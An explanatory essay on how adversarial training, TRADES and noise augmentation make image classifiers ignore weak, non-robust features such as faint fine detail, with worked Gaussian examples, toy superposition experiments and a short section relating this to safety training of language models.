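# What robustness objectives cause models to ignore, and why it matters for safety

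## Robustness objectives and the features a model uses

In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) took a neural network that recognizes diseases in chest X-rays and trained it further so that small changes to the pixels would no longer alter its answers. The network got better at locating an enlarged heart, pneumonia and infiltration (hazy patches in the lungs), but worse at locating nodules (small round spots).

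That further training had a robustness objective, which rewards a model for keeping its output unchanged under a stated set of input changes. Developers use such objectives because ordinary networks are easy to fool, and the objectives do make them harder to fool. But a model can satisfy the objective by ignoring any features those changes could alter, and some of those features may carry real information. Most of the evidence and vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers.

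### Ordinary training and adversarial training

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training uses examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. An optimizer adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on why an answer is right, so the model can lower it by using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns a person could not see.

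In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a hardly perceptible change to a correctly classified image can make a network misclassify it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective than changes found by searching for ones that raise the network's loss. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable still left about half of the images correctly classified, while far smaller changes found by search reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images.

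Small changes to an input can change a model's output a lot, partly because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considered a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m. Shifting every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction its weight favors moves the output by ε × m × n. If ε and m are both 0.01, the output moves by only 0.01 in a model with 100 inputs, but by 10 in a model with 100,000. The researchers also trained a network on images altered in this way, an early form of adversarial training, and its error rate on such images of digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

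Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

δ is a change added to the input, S is the set of permitted changes, D is the distribution that the examples come from, and E is the average over D. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the permitted change with the highest loss. In practice, the attack starts from a random permitted change and takes several small steps in directions that increase the loss, projecting the result back into S after each step. The outer minimization then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The two alternate throughout training because the changes that most increase the loss are different for each new θ.

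Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attack may alter each input within S. Mądry and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 95.2%. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.8%. Small networks did much worse with adversarial training. Some of them assigned every image to the same class, an answer no attack can change, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

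### The perturbation budget

The set S usually contains every change up to a maximum size ε, called the perturbation budget. The norm determines how size is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For example, an image might have four pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1. One change shifts the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, so its l-infinity size is 0.1 and its l2 size is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Another change brightens only the first pixel, by 0.2, so its size is 0.2 under both norms. Both changes fit within an l2 budget of 0.2, but only the first, which is fainter and spread over the whole image, fits within an l-infinity budget of 0.1.

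In real images the gap between the norms is much wider. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the usual l-infinity budget allows an attack to change each one by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Changing every number by that much produces an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Yet the l2 budget would allow an attack to change a single number by half of the full range.

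Whoever chooses S is claiming that no change within it can alter the correct answer, because the formula keeps the label y the same for every δ. Where that claim is false, the objective trains the model to be wrong. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to people. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) remark in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set depends on the domain. This seems correct, and it is easy to forget once a number like 8/255 has become a convention.

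### TRADES and its weight

A second widely used objective makes the price of stability adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer flips. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

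$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The model's output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each class. CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered input x′ have moved from those for x, and is zero when they agree. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. (The original paper writes it as 1/λ.)

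The label y appears only in the first term. The second term rewards only keeping the output the same when the input is perturbed, so a model that ignored its input would satisfy it completely. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which ignoring the input is the best policy. The inputs lie on a line, and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that gets every label right has an error of 100% under attack, because the attack can move each point to a nearby one with the opposite label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%.

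The tradeoff is milder on real data, but raising β still increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy to 50.6% and cut clean accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the second added barely more than one. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed over the whole range.

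### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for describing what a model stops using when clean accuracy falls. The paper considers a task with two labels, +1 and −1, and defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. Such a function could measure how furry an image is, or how strongly a faint, nameless texture appears in it.

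- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label: the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst permitted change: the average of the smallest value that y · f(x + δ) can take, over all δ in S, is still at least some positive number γ.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it meets the first condition and an attack within the budget can erase or reverse the correlation.

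Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.1 on ordinary images, so the feature is mildly informative, and a permitted change can shift f by 0.3 either way. An attack can then lower the average to −0.2. The feature now points to the wrong label, and any reliance on it raises the loss that adversarial training minimizes. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the feature, even though it helps on ordinary inputs. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on S, so the same feature may be robust under a smaller budget or a different norm.

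Such features would matter little if they were only quirks of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, and then relabeling the image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "ship". A new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labeled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Robust features leaking through the alterations could explain a little of that accuracy. In a second version, the researchers chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class, and the network still reached 43.7%. Leakage cannot explain that result, which shows that the invisible patterns hold real information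 about what is in the picture.

Medical images also contain useful nonrobust features. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on five sets of medical images and found accuracy well above chance in all of them. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, training with TRADES cut accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08%. But on copies of the test images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage, the robust network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. So the features that the robust network had given up helped on clean images but hurt on degraded ones, and which effect matters more depends on the hospital's images.

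Some non-robust features mislead a model even on good photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the robust network alone was right on 4.28%. The robust network's net loss of 5.7 points therefore understates how many answers changed. Non-robust features probably explain only part of either figure, because any two separately trained networks disagree on some images.

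Adversarial training also removes some things that are not features in this sense. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network. Bugs seldom fool a second network trained in the same way, and slightly cropping or rotating the image often eliminates them. Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack, but the model loses no information when training removes a bug.

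Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in a simple statistical model no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this does not apply to image classification, because images of different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in the test sets. On that view, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but current training methods fail to find it. Both can be right, since the first result is a theorem about a constructed distribution and the second is a measurement on benchmarks. In practice, the loss of accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The robust models averaged 4 to 14 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of exactly the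 same architecture, where these existed, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It was far better on both measures than the 2017 network, but its clean accuracy was 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

### What an average leaves out

These scores are all averages that weight each class by its share of the data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) expresses both clean and robust error as the sum, over all classes, of each class's share times its error rate. If a class makes up 1% of the images and accuracy on it falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. A gain of about 0.9 points on the other images would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

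A classifier can sometimes lower its robust error by never predicting one of the classes. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, three classes form overlapping bell curves along a line, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error assigns a stretch in the middle to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower robust error. Inputs close to a border between two predictions are vulnerable, and never predicting the middle class reduces the number of borders from two to one. The class is dropped because of its position, even though it makes up 30% of the data.

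Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight and so would reveal a loss like this. It would still miss a loss within a class, such as when a detector finds large tumors but no longer finds small ones.

### Language models

Language models are made robust in a different way. A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing, then gives it safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the answers it should give. In preference optimization, people or another model compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both stages teach the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. Developers also train on versions of these requests that have been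 disguised by rewording them, translating them or placing them inside a story. The aim is similar to a robustness objective, because the model should still refuse whatever the disguise. However, no agreed norm measures how far apart two requests are in meaning, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. Because of these differences, the image results only make it plausible that safety training also makes a language model ignore things worth attending to, and the effect needs to be tested on language models directly.

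Khakzar and colleagues could see what happened to the nodules because their dataset had boxes marking the location of disease for eight of its fourteen diseases, including nodules. For the other six, their test could not have shown whether localization improved or collapsed. With any robustness objective, we therefore need to ask what the model has learned to ignore, whether it was worth keeping, and whether anyone would notice its loss.

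## How a perturbation budget removes weak features

Dobriban and colleagues derived which features a robust classifier should use in a simple statistical model, where the inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution. With an l-infinity budget of ε, the best linear classifier gives no weight to any feature whose mean is smaller than ε, no matter how many such features there are or how much they would help together.

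### The cutoff

Suppose each example has a list of features and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature j follows a normal distribution with mean yμⱼ and variance 1, where μⱼ is the feature's strength. A feature with strength 1 has the same sign as the label 84% of the time, and one with strength 0.1 only 54% of the time.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The total times y follows a bell curve with mean Σ wⱼμⱼ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, so

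$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\mu_j}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The accuracy is highest when each weight equals the feature's mean.

An l-infinity attack can move every feature by up to ε at once. The most damaging attack moves each feature in whichever direction hurts the correct answer, which costs ε|wⱼ| per feature:

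$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j \big(w_j\mu_j - \varepsilon|w_j|\big)}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Take all the means to be positive. A feature with a positive weight then adds wⱼ(μⱼ − ε) to the top of the fraction. If μⱼ is below ε, that amount is negative, and a negative weight would do even more harm, so the best weight is zero. For the other features, the formula is the clean one with every mean lowered by ε, so the best weight is the lowered mean:

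$$w_j = \max(\mu_j - \varepsilon,\; 0)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. (Unequal class sizes would shift the point at which the answer flips, but not these weights.)

For example, a dataset might have one strong feature with a mean of 1 and 400 weak features with means of 0.1. An ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean. The squared means add up to 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5, so its clean accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%. An attack with a budget of 0.12 subtracts 0.12 × (1 + 400 × 0.1) = 4.92 from the numerator. This leaves 0.08, and accuracy falls to about 51%, barely better than guessing.

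The robust classifier drops all 400 weak features, because 0.1 is less than 0.12, and uses only the strong one. It scores Φ(1) = 84.1% on clean inputs and Φ(0.88), about 81%, under attack. Smaller budgets shrink the weak features' weights without removing them:

| Budget ε | Weight of a weak feature, relative to the strong one | Robust classifier, clean | Robust classifier, under attack | Ordinary classifier, under attack |
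| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 98.4% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| 0.09 | 0.011 | 92.0% | 82.4% | 72.1% |
| 0.12 | 0 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |

Together, the weak features hold most of the evidence. A classifier that used only those 400 would have a clean accuracy of 97.7%, against 84.1% for one that used only the strong feature. With 40,000 weak features, clean accuracy would be almost 100%, but the robust classifier would still ignore them all because the cutoff applies to each feature separately. More training data would not change this, since the calculation already assumes that the distribution is known exactly.

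Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied how much this reduces clean accuracy in general. They restate a result that for such data the best robust classifier of any kind is linear, so using a more complicated classifier would not avoid the cutoff. With independent features and equally common classes, they find that robustness reduces clean accuracy unless all the nonzero means are the same size, in which case lowering them all by ε leaves their proportions unchanged. They consider such symmetry extremely unlikely in practice. But they also prove that for small budgets the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to ε², and conclude that it can be negligible.

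How small the budget must be depends on the data. In the worked example, the proof applies up to a budget of about 0.06. The loss is only 0.3 points at a budget of 0.05 but 14.6 points at 0.12, where the proof no longer applies. The loss becomes serious when the data has many useful features and the budget exceeds those features' means.

### A limit on any accurate classifier

Tsipras and colleagues used a similar model in which the conflict is sharper. Its strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Its many weak features each have mean yη, where y is the label and η is small. With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time.

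A budget of 2η, here 0.2, lets an attack shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label, and the classifier that averages them is correct about 0.1% of the time. No budget below 1 can change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier faces this choice. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. Even if all the errors of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy fall in this group, it classifies four fifths of the group correctly by following the weak features. An attack can reverse the weak features in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. These inputs then have the same combination of features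 as the first group, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four times in five, but they are now wrong. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs. (An attack on the original 5% makes every feature point to the wrong label, so the classifier gains nothing there.) The same argument caps robust accuracy at 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy.

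"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also tests for this pattern in real data, using linear classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to features that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to features below a certain level of correlation. An ordinary classifier trained on only the well-correlated features was robust without any adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is good evidence that the cutoff operates outside the constructed model, though only for linear classifiers on an easy task.

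### What counts as small

In these models, each feature is a single input number, but a visible feature of an image usually covers many pixels. The size of the change that removes it depends on the norm. If a patch of A pixels in a grayscale image differs from its surroundings by a contrast c, painting it to match them changes each pixel by c. That change has an l-infinity size of c and an l2 size of c√A.

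The table below compares four patches with the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 (about 0.031) for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. The larger patches are too big to fit in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Patch | l-infinity size | l2 size | Budgets that allow an attack to erase it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 pixels, contrast 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | l2 only |
| 100 × 100 pixels, contrast 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 | l-infinity only |
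| 2 × 2 pixels, contrast 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | both |
| 100 × 100 pixels, contrast 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | neither |

An attack with an l2 budget can erase small patches before larger ones of equal contrast, while an attack with an l-infinity budget can erase the faintest patches, whatever their area.

The area of a patch affects whether an l2 attack can erase it, but not whether an l-infinity attack can. A detector that sums the pixels of the patch gains c × A from it. An l-infinity attack can subtract ε × A from that sum, so the outcome depends only on whether c is larger than ε. An l2 attack can subtract at most ε√A, so a larger patch gives the detector a larger margin. Random noise that is independent across pixels also grows only as √A in the sum, so a large, faint patch can be very reliable in ordinary images and useless under an l-infinity attack. The same is true of the 400 weak features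 in the worked example.

If two classes differ only in whether the patch is present, an attack can make them look the same with a budget of half the patch's contrast. It fades the patch by half in images that have it and adds a half-strength patch to images that don't. The same is true in the Gaussian model, where the class means are 2μ apart and the cutoff is a budget of μ.

An l2 budget has a different effect. Dobriban and colleagues found that if the classes are equally common and the budget is smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the best robust classifier is the same as the best ordinary one, so every feature keeps its weight. In the worked example, an attack with an l2 budget of 1 could cancel the strong feature entirely, but if spread evenly over the 400 weak features, it would move each by only 0.05. Under attack, the ordinary classifier, which uses all 401 features, would still be right 89.2% of the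 time, compared with 50% for a classifier that used only the strong feature. The weak features that an l-infinity budget removes therefore provide most of the protection under an l2 budget, so robust training does not always remove weak features.

### Feature dropping in a small neural network

A neural network must also store its features in a limited number of internal dimensions. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer that outputs 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that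 each is absent from most inputs, because few features are then active at once and the network can learn to cut off small false activations.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the standard small network for studying superposition and linked it to adversarial examples. An attack can slightly activate many features that all overlap with one target feature. Their tiny contributions can together push the target over its threshold, much as many small pixel changes add up in a linear model.

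Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks, on data of varying sparsity, to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct all 100. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired off in opposite directions. They then trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with an l2 budget of 10% of the input's size. These networks had less superposition at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

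Gorton and Lewis found signs of the same effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but the evidence is less direct because nobody can count the features of a real network. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of directions in a large learned dictionary. For the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, the robust networks' activity may vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to rebuild regardless of how the features overlap. They also could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

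Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network abandon some features, so fewer have to share the space. He used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but gave 30 of the features an amplitude of 6.0 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. He tested four levels of sparsity, at which each feature was absent from 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. At every level, adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and no others. At the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features, so the network could represent the weak ones but dropped them when it had to withstand attacks.

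In an earlier experiment in the same paper, all the features had the same amplitude, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Adversarial training therefore drops extra features even when no group is obviously weak, and when there is a weak group, it drops that one.

The split of 70 and 30 was clean largely because of the chosen amplitudes. The attack's l2 budget was 10% of the average input size, or roughly 1. That is several times the largest value a weak feature can take, and well below the value of an active strong feature (4.7 or more). No features had values between these two ranges, so the experiment could not show where the cutoff falls or how gradual it is. Elimadi notes that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the two amplitudes. He also left out the sparsity levels at which the two kinds of training gave similar results, so "every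 level tested" means four levels within a range where he had already seen a difference.

The task also matters, because the toy network reconstructs features instead of predicting labels, and an error on a feature of amplitude 0.2 adds very little to its loss. It therefore gains almost nothing from its weak features, whereas those in the Gaussian example added 14.6 points of accuracy. This difference in task may also explain why an l2 budget removed weak features here but none in the Gaussian model. Hundreds of weak features could combine to support a single answer in the Gaussian model, but the toy network has to reproduce each one separately. The experiment shows that a trained network can discard features selectively, as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence of how many useful features a real classifier discards.

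### Whether the loss is avoidable

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, still presents the trade-off as a property of certain distributions. The dispute is about whether the distribution of photographs is one of them.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* uses measured distances between classes to argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. If two classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, such a classifier must exist, because it can assign each input to the class with the nearest member, and no permitted change can move an input closer to the other class. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while the usual budget is 0.031. For handwritten digits, the figures are 0.737 and 0.1. Two other datasets also met the condition once the researchers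 set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. The paper points out that the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet it, because its bell curves overlap.

However, the distances between images in a dataset are weak evidence about the distances between classes. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the worked example above. Even the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 2 in some feature, far more than the required 0.24, because there are 401 features in which they could differ. The sample would pass the test, but no classifier can exceed 81.1% robust accuracy on new examples. A classifier may be perfectly robust on a fixed set of images because it has memorized where those images lie.

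People's judgments suggest a similar problem in CIFAR-10 itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network within the usual budget, showed people the altered images, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. The study was small, but if it is right, some images lie within 0.031 of a point where the correct answer changes, even though every image from another class in the dataset is much farther away. On those images the objective trains the model to ignore a real difference, and better training would not fix that.

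The paper makes a stronger case against current training methods. On CIFAR-10, its adversarially trained network reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43.5% on test images. The network could therefore fit the robustness objective, and most of its failures came from not generalizing to new images. The researchers then added dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, this raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network scored 96.7% on clean images, so dropout closed almost half of the gap in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped much less, raising clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network.

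Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of distributions. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. That linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of one input number, which an attack can change. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family.

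The most recent theory gives some support to both sides. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, recount Nakkiran's earlier argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy, and that accuracy falls because the classifiers used are not complex enough. They then study the two-class case with a classifier whose boundary can take any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the best robust classifier's boundary and the ideal boundary is at most proportional to the perturbation budget ε if the ideal boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Under these conditions, a small budget can therefore move the boundary only a little.

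The guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. In the smooth case, the allowed distance is typically proportional to both the number of inputs and ε. In the worked example, with 401 features and a budget of 0.12, the product is about 48, while each feature has a standard deviation of 1. Unless the remaining factors are very small, the result does not limit the loss there at all. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle, because extending the proof from a known distribution to a finite training set requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With a budget of 0.1 and only ten inputs, that is roughly 10²⁰ examples. Real images do not fill the space of possible pixel values, so far fewer examples may be enough for them, but the theorem does not show that.

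Experiments with very large training sets support this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 and reached 74% robust accuracy, three percentage points above the previous record. Based on the trend across their models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would have taken about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. They concluded that the field needs better training algorithms and architectures, as well as attacks that never change the correct label.

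Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off is unavoidable, because superposition allows a network to perform like a much larger one, and a robust network would have to give up some of that capacity. On this view, a larger network could still recover the lost features, so the trade-off would only limit what a network of a given size can do. Their evidence does not establish that superposition is the main cause.

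As of late 2026, researchers had not settled the matter. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists remedies that include extra unlabeled data and new ways of weighting the training examples. Both causes are probably at work. Better training and more data have recovered much of the lost accuracy since 2017, so that part of the loss was avoidable. But some of the remaining loss probably comes from budgets that are too large for some of the features in the images, and more data will not recover that part. Tsipras and colleagues saw a hint of this when they varied the size of the training set. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few images, but the robust network fell behind the ordinary one as they added more. With more data, an ordinary network can learn to use more weak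 features, including those below the cutoff that a robust network has to ignore.

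## Fine detail and high spatial frequencies

In a photograph, many of the features too weak to survive perturbations within the budget are fine details, such as the weave of cloth or the grain of fur. Researchers study them by splitting images into spatial frequencies.

### Images as sums of waves

Any grayscale image is a sum of striped patterns in which the brightness rises and falls smoothly. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low-frequency patterns have a few wide stripes and carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high-frequency patterns have many narrow stripes and carry texture and sharp edges. Each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one, so the highest frequency along one side of an image is half the number of pixels along that side. That is 16 cycles for a CIFAR-10 image and 112 for an ImageNet photograph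 at the usual size of 224 pixels.

The Fourier transform measures how much of each pattern an image x contains:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

Here x(m, n) is the brightness of one pixel in an image of M × N pixels, and u and v count the cycles along the two sides. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of the pattern and whose angle, called the phase, gives the position of the stripes. The squared magnitude is the pattern's energy. An inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

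A row of four pixels might have brightnesses of 0.72, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.28. These are the sum of an average of 0.5, a broad wave (+0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and a fine wave (+0.02, −0.02, +0.02, −0.02). The usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, about 0.031, lets an attack erase the fine wave but only weaken the broad one from 0.2 to about 0.17.

Natural images have the same imbalance, with most of their energy at low frequencies. The l2 norm gives a similar result, because the transform preserves the sum of squares apart from a constant factor. Erasing a pattern therefore takes an l2 change as large as the pattern, and a fixed budget can overwrite more of the fine detail than of the broad shapes. Fine detail is easy to erase because it is usually faint. High-contrast narrow stripes would be as hard to erase as broad stripes of the same contrast.

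This faint detail still carries information. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed everything but high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving images in which a person could see almost nothing. A network trained and tested on these images still picked the right class out of a thousand more than half the time. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, so that the photographs looked like blobs of color, accuracy was above 30%.

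### Noise, fog and contrast

Another common robustness objective, Gaussian noise augmentation, adds random noise to every pixel of the training images without changing their labels. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear classifier to show that this method has much in common with adversarial training. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image made with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, a typical noisy copy is at an l2 distance of 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Reducing errors under noise moves the nearest error farther from the original.

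Ford and colleagues compared ordinary, adversarially trained and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of damaged CIFAR-10 images with five levels of severity. Both robustness objectives raised average accuracy, but they made the networks much worse in fog and at low contrast:

| Damage to the test images | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
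| Average of 15 kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (random grain) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog, all severities | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Reduced contrast, all severities | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Reduced contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. About 8 points of that drop also appeared on clean images and at the mildest contrast change, because adversarial training lowers accuracy in general. The other 22 points or so came from the loss of contrast. Adversarial training helped on three of the five kinds of blur and slightly hurt on the other two.

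Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on frequency. They subtracted each original image from its damaged copy and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it is strong at high frequencies compared with a natural image, and many blurs remove or alter high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. If robust training makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, it should do better than an ordinary network under noise and blur but worse in fog, where the ordinary network could still use the fine detail that remains visible.

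The researchers mapped each network's sensitivity by adding stripes of a single frequency and fixed strength to the test images, recording the error rate, and repeating this for every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The two robust networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. This low-frequency difference was clearer with random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, where the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either robust network.

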